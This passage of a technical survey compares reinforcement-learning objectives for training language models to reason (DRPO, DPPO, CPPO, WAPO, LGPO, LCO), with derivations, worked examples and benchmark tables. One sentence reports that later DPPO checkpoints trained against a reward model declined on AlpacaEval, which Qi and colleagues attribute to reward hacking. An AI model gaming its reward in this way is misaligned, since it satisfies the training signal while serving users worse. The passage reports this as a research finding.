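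GRPO and SPO were often unstable, especially at 8-bit precision, where they tended to collapse early. The unrestricted objective sometimes performed very well but got worse in three settings. On the 4-billion-parameter model, its accuracy dropped from 25% to 17%.

The comparison with DPPO is closer than the main results suggest, because those results used only $\delta=0.15$ for DPPO. When Yao and colleagues tried other thresholds, 0.15 remained the best at 16-bit precision and still trailed DRPO. With 8-bit numbers throughout, 0.6 was best and performed about as well as DRPO. Part of DRPO's advantage at 8-bit precision is that one setting worked everywhere.

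However, the experiments used $\delta=12.5$. With the published formula, this keeps every weight between 0.92 and 1.08. A probability cannot change by more than 1, so the change could never reach the boundary and the weight could never turn negative. Yao and colleagues attribute most of the gain to correction beyond the boundary, because a variant that applied the penalty only outside DPPO's trust region did about as well, but this explanation does not fit the published formula and setting. Unless the software scales the penalty differently, the tested method was close to the unrestricted objective, and its better results need another explanation.

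The ablations support weighting the penalty by $|A_t|$, since removing $|A_t|$ lowered accuracy and made training less stable in both settings tested. Without it, a token would stop after moving by $\delta A_t$, so its limit would depend on the size of the advantage. For example, if one of eight responses is correct and the baseline is the average reward, the correct response has an advantage of 0.875 and each wrong one has −0.125. Tokens in the correct response could then move seven times as far as tokens in the wrong ones.

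Standard KL and total-variation penalties also did worse, and their gradients help to explain why. Yao and colleagues gave each penalty a coefficient of $|A_t|/2\delta$:

- The simplest estimate of the forward KL is $-\log\rho_t$. Penalising it always pushes the sampled token's probability up. In a good response this strengthens the reward's push, so the token's own gradient never reaches a stopping point.
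- The K3 estimate, $\rho_t-1-\log\rho_t$, can stop a token in either direction, but at a fixed ratio. With $\delta=0.2$ the limits are 1.67 and 0.71, and the rare and common tokens get weights of about −1.5 and 0.41. This repeats PPO's mistake of restraining the wrong token.
- Penalising $|\rho_t-1|$, the sampled form of total variation, multiplies every gradient that moves away from the rollout policy by $1-1/(2\delta)$, however far the token has moved. If $\delta$ is below 0.5, the penalty opposes even the smallest move, and if it is above 0.5, the token never stops.

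In a sweep on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, no KL penalty strength matched DRPO. These results concern penalties that keep the policy near the rollout policy, so they are not evidence against KL penalties that keep it near a fixed reference.

### Cumulative budgets, Trust Region Masking and entropy ratios

DPPO and DRPO treat every position in a response alike. In the improvement bound, however, a change at token $t$ affects all $T-t$ tokens after it, so early changes matter more. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, use this in Cumulative Prefix-divergence Policy Optimization (CPPO). It keeps DPPO's mask but requires

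$$w_tD_t\le\delta\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{j\le t}w_jD_j\;\le\;\delta+\delta_b\sum_{j<t}w_j,$$

where the weight $w_t$ here depends only on position and falls steadily from 1 at the first token to 0.8 at the last. At $\delta=0.15$, a token may move by 0.15 at the start of a response and 0.1875 at the end, so the common token's fall of 0.19 is just too large everywhere.

The second condition sets a budget for the response so far. If $\delta_b=0.015$ and the first 20 tokens have moved by 0.02 on average, they have used 0.4 while the budget has grown by only 0.3. This lowers the limit for the next token from 0.15 to about 0.05. For models without earlier reasoning training, Mao and colleagues let the budget rise, within limits, for responses that had moved further, so the constraint was looser in those runs than the formula suggests.

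Trust Region Masking, from Li and colleagues, discards a whole response if the KL divergence at any token exceeds a threshold. At their threshold of 0.05, it would discard a response containing the common token's change but could keep one containing the rare token's change. They argue that dropping a single token from the loss leaves the two policies as far apart as before, so it cannot restore the theoretical guarantee.

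The same is true of dropping a response, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The guarantee requires the divergence to be small for every text that could arise, in which case the mask would have nothing to remove. They therefore see the mask as a check on that assumption and as protection against very noisy gradients. The mask is also more likely to discard longer responses. If each token has a 0.01% chance of breaking the limit, it discards about 10% of 1,000-token responses and 63% of 10,000-token ones.

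In a test on Qwen3-8B-Base, limiting either the largest or the average divergence kept training stable, while PPO's clipping did not. Looser versions of the two limits kept training stable only when used together.

Mao and colleagues compared these methods on four Qwen3 models. The table gives average accuracy on three years of AIME problems.

| Method | 1.7B | 1.7B-Base | 8B-Base | 30B-A3B-Base |
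|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, raised upper bound | 27.91% | 8.89% | 23.96% | 38.19% |
| CISPO | 28.82% | 11.87% | 29.58% | collapsed |
| DPPO | 28.19% | 10.90% | 28.89% | 49.23% |
| Trust Region Masking, largest divergence | 25.21% | 9.72% | 26.73% | 20.27% |
| Trust Region Masking, average divergence | 26.87% | 11.70% | 27.98% | 48.96% |
| CPPO | 31.88% | 12.78% | 31.11% | 54.79% |

DPPO beats GRPO on every model. It trails CISPO slightly on the three smaller models but beats it on the mixture-of-experts model, where CISPO collapsed. CPPO's lead over DPPO is more informative than the other comparisons, because both methods used the same top-20 measure and the same $\delta$. In the ablations, the position weights and the budget each helped on their own, and shuffling the position weights reduced the benefit. But each run is scored at the checkpoint that did best on the AIME problems themselves,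 which can hide a later decline. Xiangxin Zhou is an author of the DPPO, DRPO and CPPO papers, so these comparisons are not independent replications.

Su and colleagues instead limit the change in entropy, which depends on the probabilities of all the tokens, not just the sampled one. Their method, entropy ratio clipping, keeps PPO's clip but also drops any token where the ratio of new to old entropy falls outside 0.95 to 1.05. In their four-token example, the entropy rises from 0.42 to 0.67, so the method drops the sampled token even though its probability ratio is 0.965.

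The rule also drops the common token. Whether it drops the rare token depends on the rest of the distribution. If one other token holds all the remaining probability, the rare token's rise multiplies the entropy by about 55, and the rule drops it. If the remaining probability has an entropy of 2 nats, the rise multiplies the entropy by only 1.02, and the rule keeps the token. Entropy can also stay the same when the distribution changes a lot, for example when the probabilities of two tokens change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9.

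Adding the rule to DAPO gave these AIME scores for two DeepSeek reasoning models:

| Model | AIME 2024, DAPO | AIME 2024, with entropy rule | AIME 2025, DAPO | AIME 2025, with entropy rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 42.0% | 44.2% | 30.3% | 31.8% |
| 7B | 62.0% | 62.1% | 45.9% | 48.4% |

The entropy rule dropped about 20% of tokens, compared with 0.02% for PPO's clip. Most of the tokens the entropy rule dropped were nearly certain choices, such as parts of mathematical notation, where a tiny change in entropy is large in relative terms. On the larger model, the combination also scored higher than GSPO.

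### Where repeated updates lead

Like any rollout anchor used alone, these limits move with the policy, so they don't limit its total change over many rounds. If a token's probability starts at 0.0001 and rises to its limit in every round, it approaches 1 after 51 rounds under PPO's clip, 38 under DAPO's, and 5 if it can rise by 0.2 per round.

The limits can also change which policy training reaches. In the earlier example, the wrong response A and the correct responses B and C start at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The following results assume that each response is a single token and that every round reaches its exact optimum. SPO raises B and C by the same factor, so they end at 0.667 and 0.333, as they would with a KL rollout anchor. DRPO instead adds the same amount of probability to each. With $\delta=0.2$, the first round takes them to 0.354 and 0.254, and once A has disappeared they settle at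 0.55 and 0.45. In this idealised case DRPO makes the correct answers more equal, but only as a side effect of the shape of its penalty. The final split still depends on the starting policy and does not correspond to any fixed $\beta$.

A learned reward makes the lack of an endpoint more serious. Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 against a reward model. At step 150, DPPO had a reward of 51.32 and GRPO 36.70, and DPPO also won more comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0:

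| Model | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 69.38% | 59.39% |
| GRPO | 72.20% | 77.05% |
| DPPO | 79.93% | 80.90% |

By step 450, DPPO's reward had reached 70.27, but the later checkpoints did worse on AlpacaEval, which Qi and colleagues attribute to reward hacking.

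## Removing updates that cause collapse: WAPO and LGPO

Limits such as PPO's clip and DPPO's mask are based on the idea that training collapses when the policy drifts too far from the rollout policy. YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) question this in *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*. They used DAPO to train the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3-3B on OTT-QA, a set of questions that require searching tables and passages. Tightening the lower clip blocked more of the tokens that had diverged from the rollout policy, but training still collapsed and entropy did not fall.

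This objection applies more strongly to the importance ratio than to the idea of drift. The tighter clip mostly blocked updates to unlikely tokens, as DPPO's account of ratio clipping would predict. YSS and colleagues nevertheless examine how each update changes the next-token distribution instead of considering distance.

### How one token's update moves the others

Suppose the policy samples token $s$, and the software takes a small step of size $\eta$ up the gradient of $A\log p_s$. Each logit changes by

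$$\Delta z_i=\eta A\,(\mathbf 1[i=s]-p_i).$$

With a positive advantage, the step raises the sampled token's logit and lowers every other logit in proportion to that token's probability. A token gains probability if its logit changes by more than the probability-weighted average, which is $\eta A(p_s-C)$ with $C=\sum_k p_k^2$. For every token except the sampled one, this gives

$$\Delta p_i\approx\eta A\,p_i\,(C-p_s-p_i).$$

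Take three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so that $C=0.46$, and reward the third with an advantage of 1.

| Token | Probability | Logit change / η | Probability change / η |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.144 |
| Second | 0.3 | −0.3 | +0.018 |
| Third (sampled) | 0.1 | +0.9 | +0.126 |

The second token's logit falls, but by less than the average fall of 0.36, so it gains probability even though the policy did not sample it. Penalising the third token reverses the sign of every change, and the most likely token then gains the most.

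### Four kinds of update

YSS and colleagues call a sampled token a "peak" if $p_s\ge C$ and a "valley" if $p_s<C$. Since $C$ is the average probability of the tokens that the policy samples, a peak is at least as likely as a typical sample. Combining this with the sign of the advantage gives four kinds of update. To first order, each changes the entropy $H$ by

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta A\Big[p_s\log p_s-\sum_k p_k^2\log p_k+H\,(p_s-C)\Big].$$

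In the example, the bracket is 0.135 for the first token, −0.190 for the second and −0.238 for the third. Rewarding the first token therefore lowers entropy, while rewarding either of the others raises it. Penalising a token has the opposite effect to rewarding it.

The rule holds for every valley and for the most likely token, but it can fail for other peaks. With probabilities 0.14, 0.46 and 0.40, the third token is a peak, yet rewarding it raises entropy slightly. *STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact dividing line, which is about 0.50 in the first example. It also proves that the bracket averages to zero over the policy's own samples, so to first order, entropy changes only when advantages are related to token probabilities.

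YSS and colleagues tested the predictions by training SmolLM3-3B on NuminaMath-LEAN, a set of mathematics problems, with only one kind of update at a time.

| Update | Predicted entropy | Result when used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reward a peak | Usually falls | Stable, but reward soon levels off |
| Reward a valley | Rises | Collapse into random text |
| Penalise a peak | Usually rises | Collapse into random text |
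| Penalise a valley | Falls | Early gains, then collapse into repetitive text |

Each of these runs lacks the updates that would normally push entropy the other way, so a collapse does not prove that the same updates do harm in ordinary training. Runs that combine two kinds of update are more informative. Training on rewards alone was stable and did about as well as DAPO. With penalties alone, the model learned quickly but later collapsed, and with peaks alone, it collapsed quickly. Both failed combinations penalise peaks, so that update is the most likely cause.

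Researchers who hold the drift view have reached a similar conclusion. Qi and colleagues suggest that severely penalising likely tokens damages what the model already knows. *ARLArena* (2026) traces collapse in agent training to below-average responses with low importance ratios, and finds that masking them stabilises training. Collapse may therefore depend on the combination of the advantage's sign and how far the policy has moved.

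The entropy formula may also explain why the clipping test failed. Penalising valleys lowers entropy, and a tighter lower clip removes many of those updates, so entropy can rise more easily. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also reports that clipping penalties raises entropy and clipping rewards lowers it, even when the rewards are random. The effect depends on pretrained models putting most of their probability on a few tokens.

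In *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) then used the formula to filter updates. They chose four set-ups in which Qwen3-4B or Gemma3-4B collapsed, all with loose clipping, and computed each token's predicted entropy change, leaving out the learning rate. Removing updates with a predicted rise above 0.1 or 0.2 kept all four runs stable. Also removing updates with a predicted change below −0.1 made all four collapse earlier than they had with no filter. On MATH, for example, Gemma collapsed at about 500 steps without a filter and at about 250 with both filters.

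The two-sided filter removes more updates than the one-sided filter, so training on fewer updates cannot by itself explain the benefit. The formula is only a guide to direction because it treats each position separately, while a real update changes weights that all tokens share.

### WAPO

Winner Advantage Policy Optimization (WAPO) keeps only responses with a positive advantage:

$$\frac{1}{GT}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_t \max(A_i,0)\,\min(\rho_{i,t},\,1+\varepsilon).$$

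Here $T$ is a fixed maximum length, so short answers get no extra weight. YSS and colleagues found that answers became terser during training with RAFT++, a positive-only method that averages over each response's own length.

Suppose rewards are right or wrong, the baseline is the group average $\bar r$, and the policy solves the prompt with probability $q$. A correct response has advantage $1-\bar r$. Each of the other $G-1$ responses fails with probability $1-q$, and the average of $r\,\nabla\log\pi$ is $\nabla q$, so on fresh samples the expected update is

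$$\Big(1-\frac1G\Big)(1-q)\,\nabla q.$$

WAPO discards the wrong responses, which would have added $(1-1/G)\,q\,\nabla q$ to the expected update. It therefore keeps 90% of the expected update on a prompt that the model solves one time in ten, and 10% on a prompt that it solves nine times in ten. Also dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, makes the weight on $\nabla q$ proportional to $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$, which favours hard prompts more strongly.

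For a single prompt, WAPO's expected update has the same direction as in ordinary reward maximisation. WAPO therefore does not change which policies are optimal and does nothing to preserve the proportions among correct answers.

The next table compares WAPO with the best of GRPO, DAPO and GSPO. WAPO's score comes first in each cell. HotpotQA, like OTT-QA, requires searching for evidence.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Gemma3-4B |
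|---|---|---|---|
| OTT-QA | 37.4 / 27.6 (GSPO) | 29.6 / 32.6 (DAPO) | 13.7 / 10.5 (GSPO) |
| HotpotQA | 45.8 / 41.3 (GSPO) | 43.6 / 42.4 (GRPO) | 34.9 / 24.4 (GSPO) |
| MATH-500 | 78.9 / 79.5 (GRPO) | 74.9 / 75.9 (GSPO) | 66.9 / 67.2 (GRPO) |
| NuminaMath-LEAN | 62.0 / 65.2 (GSPO) | 57.6 / 58.8 (DAPO) | 42.8 / 44.3 (GSPO) |

WAPO scored highest in five of the six question-answering comparisons but in none of the mathematics ones. None of its 12 runs collapsed, while six DAPO runs and one GRPO run did. No GSPO run collapsed either, even though GSPO learns from failures, so training can be stable without removing failures.

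The baselines also used unusually loose clipping. GRPO used $\varepsilon=9$, which lets a ratio rise to 10 and sets no effective lower limit, since ratios cannot be negative. YSS and colleagues report that this setting worked best in their tuning, but it left GRPO with little protection against large penalties.

### What is lost when failures no longer teach

By the formulas above, failures contribute a share $q$ of the expected update, in the same direction as successes. So on average, removing them mainly slows learning on prompts that the model usually solves, though the effect can be quite different in a finite sample.

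*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by either only rewarding its correct responses or only penalising its wrong ones. Rewarding correct responses improved single-attempt accuracy but made the model worse than it started when it had more than eight attempts. Penalising wrong responses improved results up to 256 attempts and kept entropy close to its starting level.

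Sampling noise may explain the contrast. When the model always solves a prompt, correct-only training without a baseline keeps reinforcing whichever responses it samples. Those updates carry no information about correctness, and such noise lowered entropy in the experiments behind conditional KL. Wrong-only training makes no update on such a prompt, and neither does WAPO, because its advantages are then zero. WAPO may therefore lose less variety than Zhu and colleagues found with correct-only training.

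WAPO's results partly support this. After training on NuminaMath-LEAN, Qwen3-4B solved 36.4% of AIME 2025 problems per attempt with WAPO and 45.1% with GRPO. With 32 attempts at each problem, it solved 76.7% with WAPO and 70.0% with GRPO. The benchmark has only 30 problems, so WAPO's lead at 32 attempts is just two problems, but there is no sign that WAPO narrowed the range of solutions more than GRPO did.

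Discarding failures also assumes that a pass is trustworthy, but some checkers can reliably reject a bad answer and not confirm a good one. For these cases, *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) learns only from rejected responses. It uses them only when another response to the same prompt passed, because when every response fails, nothing indicates where the probability should go. A less drastic option is to rebalance the positive and negative signals, as *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) does for search agents, where it links collapse to a persistent excess of negative advantages.

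### LGPO's theorem and gate

In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) select updates by likelihood. They first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the Countdown puzzle for 300 steps, with two updates per batch. GRPO normally multiplies each token's gradient by the importance ratio. Removing this multiplication made little difference, but removing the clip made training unstable.

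Dr. GRPO was an exception, with a final reward of 0.73 without the clip and 0.74 with it. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its smaller updates, which result from not dividing by the standard deviation. Part of the reason GRPO needs a clip may therefore be that it does divide by the standard deviation.

Their replacement for the clip starts from a theorem about sensitivity. Suppose one outcome's probability changes from $p$ to $p+\delta$. For small changes, the KL divergence between the old and new distributions is about $\tfrac12\sum_i(\Delta p_i)^2/p_i$. This is smallest when the other outcomes keep their relative proportions, which gives

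$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\frac{\delta^2}{2}\left(\frac1p+\frac1{1-p}\right)=\frac{\delta^2}{2p(1-p)}.$$

A change of 0.01 thus requires at least 0.0002 at $p=0.5$ and 0.0026 at $p=0.98$. Zhang and colleagues conclude that updates to very likely responses are risky.

However, the theorem compares equal changes in probability, which gradient steps do not produce. With two outcomes and one logit each, a plain gradient step gives $\delta\approx2\eta A\,p(1-p)^2$. The KL divergence is about $2\eta^2A^2p(1-p)^3$, which is roughly 8,000 times smaller at $p=0.98$ than at $p=0.5$. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Adam optimiser makes up for small gradients. But Adam rescales the combined update to each weight, not each token's contribution to it, so support for their method has to come from the experiments.

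Likelihood-Gated Policy Optimization (LGPO) computes a response's average log-probability per token under the current policy,

$$\bar\ell=\frac1{|y|}\sum_t\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

and drops the response if $\bar\ell>-0.15$, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability above 0.86. The remaining responses get the ordinary policy gradient, with no ratio and no clip. The gate is rather coarse. A response with 90 tokens at probability 0.99 and ten at 0.3 has an average of −0.13, so the gate drops it despite its ten uncertain choices.

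On Countdown, the gate removed 24.7% of all tokens. About half of these had zero advantage and would have taught the model nothing, 45% had a negative advantage and 6% a positive one. The updates that LGPO removes therefore come mostly from failed responses that the model was confident about. These responses consist largely of likely tokens, and the WAPO experiments suggest that penalising such tokens may cause collapse.

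### Controls without clipping and with a weak KL penalty

Zhang and colleagues ran several controls on Countdown with the same 3-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Updates per batch | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Neither ratio nor clip | 2 | Collapse within about 120 to 180 steps |
| Random removal at the gate's rate | 2 | Collapse within 100 steps |
| Gate for positive advantages only | 2 | Collapse |
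| Gate applied only some of the time | 2 | Collapse, sooner when the gate applied less often |
| GRPO | 1 | Collapse within 800 steps |
| GRPO with a KL penalty of 0.001 | 1 | Reward falls to zero near step 900 |
| LGPO | 1 or 2 | Stable |

The random control shows that LGPO does not work simply by training on fewer responses. The positive-only gate shows that confident failures must also be removed. Zhang and colleagues did not try removing only the confident failures, which would have tested whether confident successes do any harm.

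The result with the KL penalty gives no reason to think that KL penalties fail in general. Zhang and colleagues tested only $\beta=0.001$ with GRPO, and a penalty that weak hardly limits the final policy. If a correct answer scores one point more than a wrong one, this $\beta$ multiplies its relative probability under the tilted target by $e^{1000}$. A sufficiently strong penalty did stabilise the run that used neither the ratio nor clipping.

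LGPO matched GRPO's accuracy when both were stable. Averaged over four mathematics benchmarks, LGPO scored 26.0% on the 3-billion-parameter model and 34.0% on a 1.5-billion-parameter one, compared with 25.5% and 33.0% for GRPO. One epoch took 2.85 hours with LGPO and 3.37 hours with GRPO, because LGPO does not recompute the rollout policy's probabilities. LGPO would save much less time compared with a system that reuses the probabilities from the generation program.

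With 16 updates per batch, LGPO ended with a reward of 0.76 and an entropy of 0.80, while GRPO ended with a reward of 0.66 and an entropy of 2.21. LGPO's gate threshold needs tuning. A looser threshold led to early collapse, and with a tighter one, reward levelled off at a lower value before training became unstable.

### How far the small-task results carry

YSS and colleagues tested models of 3 to 4 billion parameters and trained only small LoRA adapters. The LGPO tests used models of at most 3 billion parameters, and most of their control experiments used a single puzzle.

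A much larger experiment contradicts part of the LGPO account. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on mathematics, with responses of up to 32,768 tokens. Their most stable method was the plain policy gradient with one update per batch, the setting in which GRPO collapsed on Countdown. This method included an importance ratio that corrected for the training-inference mismatch, and training collapsed rapidly when they removed the ratio.

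The GRPO baseline in the LGPO experiments had no such correction, because it took its old probabilities from the training program. The mismatch may therefore have contributed to the collapse that Zhang and colleagues attribute to the lack of a trust region. Adding the correction to their baseline would test this. Zheng and colleagues generated text with 8-bit numbers, which widens the mismatch, so the correction probably mattered more in their runs than it would have on Countdown. Both studies support clipping when a batch is used for several updates, since the large model also collapsed early without it.

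The entropy formula has better evidence behind it at scale, but that evidence doesn't support using it to delete updates. In the runs that Luo and colleagues studied, GRPO's entropy fell towards zero instead of rising. They responded by giving 10% more weight to the least likely tenth of tokens in above-average responses whenever average entropy dropped below 0.3. These tokens are mostly rewarded valleys, which caused collapse when YSS and colleagues trained on them alone.

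With this change, a 7-billion-parameter model trained stably for 5,000 steps. A 32-billion-parameter model averaged 60.7% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 56.1% for an improved version of GRPO. When Luo and colleagues doubled the weight and removed the entropy check, entropy grew out of control. The update can therefore stabilise or destabilise training, depending on its weight and on whether entropy is already rising or falling.

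## Training towards target logits: LCO and TROLL

WAPO and LGPO filter updates, but each remaining update still specifies only a direction. How far the probabilities move depends on the learning rate, the optimiser and the number of steps. An alternative is to calculate a target next-token distribution and train the model to match it.

### A logit shift is an exponential tilt

Suppose the rollout policy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Adding 1 to the second token's logit multiplies its weight by $e$, so the weights become 0.7, 0.544 and 0.1. Dividing by their sum, 1.344, gives probabilities of 0.521, 0.405 and 0.074, with the first token still seven times as likely as the third.

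More generally, adding $A(v)/\beta$ to the logit of every token $v$ gives

$$\pi^\star(v)=\frac{\pi_{\rm old}(v)\,e^{A(v)/\beta}}{\sum_u\pi_{\rm old}(u)\,e^{A(u)/\beta}}.$$

This is the same exponential tilt, applied to a single token with the rollout policy as the anchor, so $\beta$ here is the strength of that anchor. The normalising sum runs over the vocabulary, so the software can compute it exactly. It cannot do this for the sum over whole responses, and *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) analyses a method that replaces the logarithm of that sum with the average reward.

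The update predates its use in language models. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that natural policy gradient takes this form for a softmax policy. Natural policy gradient measures a step by how much it changes the distribution rather than how much it changes the weights.

The tilt also resembles DPPO in giving rare tokens more room to change than PPO's clip does, and common tokens less. DPPO's two example tokens have rollout probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.99. If $A/\beta$ is 1 for the rare token and −1 for the common one, the tilt's targets are 0.00027 and 0.973. PPO's clip stops the rare token at 0.00012 but lets the common one fall to 0.792.

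### Why PPO's gradient can grow as its loss falls

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity*, build a training method on this target, called Logits Convex Optimization (LCO). Their starting point is that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given text, is much more stable than reinforcement learning. For a given token $a$, the gradients of the two losses on the logit of token $v$ are

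$$\text{supervised: }\ \pi(v)-\mathbf 1[v=a],\qquad \text{PPO, unclipped: }\ \rho A\,\big(\pi(v)-\mathbf 1[v=a]\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the importance ratio. The supervised gradient shrinks to zero as the model learns the token. For PPO, the gradient on the sampled token's own logit has size

$$\frac{|A|}{\pi_{\rm old}(a)}\;\pi(a)\,\big(1-\pi(a)\big),$$

which is largest at a probability of 0.5. If training pushes a token towards 0.5 from either side, the gradient grows while the loss falls.

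In this example, a token has a rollout probability of 0.9 and an advantage of −1, so its target probability with $\beta=1$ is 0.768. The last column uses the version of LCO that minimises a KL divergence from the target. Positive gradients lower the logit.

| Current probability | PPO loss | PPO gradient | LCO gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.900 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.132 |
| 0.800 | 0.89 | 0.178 | 0.032 |
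| 0.768 | 0.85 | 0.198 | 0 |
| 0.720 | 0.80 | 0.224 | −0.048 |

PPO's gradient more than doubles before the clip cuts it off at 0.72, whereas LCO's gradient shrinks to zero as the policy reaches the target and reverses if the policy overshoots.

### Logits convexity and what it guarantees

Chen and colleagues call a loss logits convex if, as a function of the logits, it never curves downwards. Formally, its matrix of second derivatives has no negative eigenvalues. Along a direction $d$ in logit space, the curvature of the supervised loss is the variance of $d$ under the policy, which cannot be negative. The curvature of the unclipped PPO loss is

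$$\rho A\left[\mathrm{Var}_\pi(d)-\big(d_a-\mathbb{E}_\pi[d]\big)^2\right],$$

which can have either sign, so the PPO loss is not logits convex.

The loss is locally convex when the advantage is positive and the token's probability is at least 0.5, because the bracket is then never negative. When the advantage is negative and the vocabulary has three or more tokens, the loss always curves downwards in some direction. This fits the evidence from WAPO that negative-advantage updates are more dangerous than positive ones.

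Convexity matters because of a result about the direction of the gradient. Let $\theta$ be the current weights, $\theta^*$ nearby weights that nearly minimise the loss, and $z$ the logits. Then

$$\langle\nabla_\theta\mathcal L,\;\theta-\theta^*\rangle\;\approx\;\langle\nabla_z\mathcal L,\;z_\theta-z_{\theta^*}\rangle\;\ge\;0.$$

A small step down the gradient therefore does not lead away from $\theta^*$. The inequality follows from convexity, while the approximation requires the logits to change almost linearly with the weights between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$.

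To test this assumption, Chen and colleagues measured how much PPO changed the weights of Qwen3-4B. After 4,000 steps, the change was 0.04% of the weights' overall size. They acknowledge that a small change does not prove near-linearity, since small changes in some directions can sharply alter a network's output. The measurements also stop before the PPO run in their training curves began to oscillate, which happened after about 6,000 steps.

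The result applies to one fixed target and an exact gradient. It does not guarantee that the advantages are accurate, that the step size is small enough, or that a sequence of changing targets leads to a good policy. A method can also work without convexity. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) points out that expected reward is non-concave in the parameters, yet exact gradient ascent on a softmax policy converges to the best policy. Its shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to one over the number of steps.

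### LCO's three losses

LCO sets the target logits to $z^\star(v)=z_{\rm old}(v)+A(v)/\beta$ and offers three ways to fit them. Here $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary.

| Loss | Formula | Gradient on the logit of $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | $\frac{1}{\lvert V\rvert}\sum_v(z(v)-z^\star(v))^2$ | $\frac{2}{\lvert V\rvert}(z(v)-z^\star(v))$ |
| Log-cosh | $\frac{1}{\lvert V\rvert}\sum_v\log\cosh(z(v)-z^\star(v))$ | $\frac{1}{\lvert V\rvert}\tanh(z(v)-z^\star(v))$ |
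| Forward KL | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\,\Vert\,\pi)$ | $\pi(v)-\pi^\star(v)$ |

Log-cosh behaves like squared error for small differences and like absolute error for large ones, so a single badly estimated advantage has a limited effect. All three losses are convex in the logits, and their gradients shrink to zero as the losses do.

The squared-error and log-cosh losses penalise adding the same constant to every logit, even though this doesn't change the output probabilities. If every logit is 1 above its target, the probabilities are right and the KL loss is zero, but the squared error is 1 and the log-cosh loss is 0.43. Chen and colleagues argue that their choice of constant keeps the target as close as possible to the old logits, provided that the advantages' unweighted average over the vocabulary is zero. Ordinary advantages average to zero only when weighted by the policy's probabilities.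 Subtracting the unweighted average from the advantages would meet the condition without changing the target distribution.

Squared error and log-cosh also weight errors in all tokens' logits equally, even though most of the 151,936 tokens in Qwen3's vocabulary have almost no chance of appearing at any given position.

### Where the advantages come from

Computing the target requires an advantage for every token in the vocabulary, but ordinary reinforcement learning provides one only for the token the policy sampled. In the main experiments, Chen and colleagues use a model they trained with DPO to score the whole vocabulary. In a separate test, they use either the same model or a rule-based check to score only the sampled token.

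DPO makes this dense signal possible by turning a model's probabilities into rewards. Under the usual interpretation, the reward for a token is a constant times $\log(\phi(v)/\phi_0(v))$, where $\phi$ is the DPO-trained model and $\phi_0$ is the model it started from. If the policy also started as $\phi_0$ and the constant equalled $\beta$, the first target would be $\phi$, so LCO would begin as distillation, with the policy learning to copy $\phi$. Later rounds with the same signal would apply the tilt again and take the policy beyond $\phi$.

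If only the sampled token has a known advantage, the simplest choice is to set the others to zero. The target then shifts one logit, as in the opening example. Averaged over samples, the shift in the logit of token $v$ is

$$\pi_{\rm old}(v)\,\frac{A(v)}{\beta},$$

so a token that the policy samples one time in a hundred gets only a hundredth of the intended shift. Squared error aims for this average.

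With the KL loss, the model learns even more slowly from rare tokens. For a small shift, the gradient from sampled token $a$ is about $\pi_{\rm old}(a)/\beta$ times the ordinary policy gradient. This removes much of the noise that rare tokens cause, but it also slows the learning of good rare tokens.

With dense advantages, the first update on the KL loss raises the logit of token $v$ in proportion to

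$$\pi_{\rm old}(v)\,\big(A(v)-\bar A\big)/\beta$$

when the shifts are small, where $\bar A$ is the average advantage under the policy. Apart from the factor $1/\beta$, this is what the ordinary policy gradient would give after averaging over every possible token. Much of LCO's early advantage could therefore come from having no sampling noise in the choice of token, whatever the shape of the loss.

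### LCO's results and the role of the dense signal

Chen and colleagues trained four policies of 3 to 4 billion parameters, each with a reward model of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the same family. They used $\beta=1$ and four random seeds. The table gives single-attempt accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks. GKD and MiniLLM are methods that distil the same reward models into the policy. The "fixed target" applies the tilt once to the initial policy without further training.

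| Method | Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-3B, AMC 2023 | Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B, AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model itself | 58.3% | 35.7% | 69.2% | 58.2% |
| Fixed target | 51.3% | 28.4% | 61.4% | 47.8% |
| PPO | 55.4% | 39.2% | 67.8% | 47.5% |
| GRPO | 57.8% | 41.8% | 67.6% | 52.0% |
| MiniLLM | 55.2% | 40.9% | 66.3% | 53.8% |
| GKD | 56.4% | 35.0% | 67.7% | 50.4% |
| LCO, squared error | 59.2% | 40.2% | 67.2% | 51.3% |
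| LCO, log-cosh | 61.4% | 39.5% | 69.4% | 52.7% |
| LCO, forward KL | 60.8% | 42.7% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

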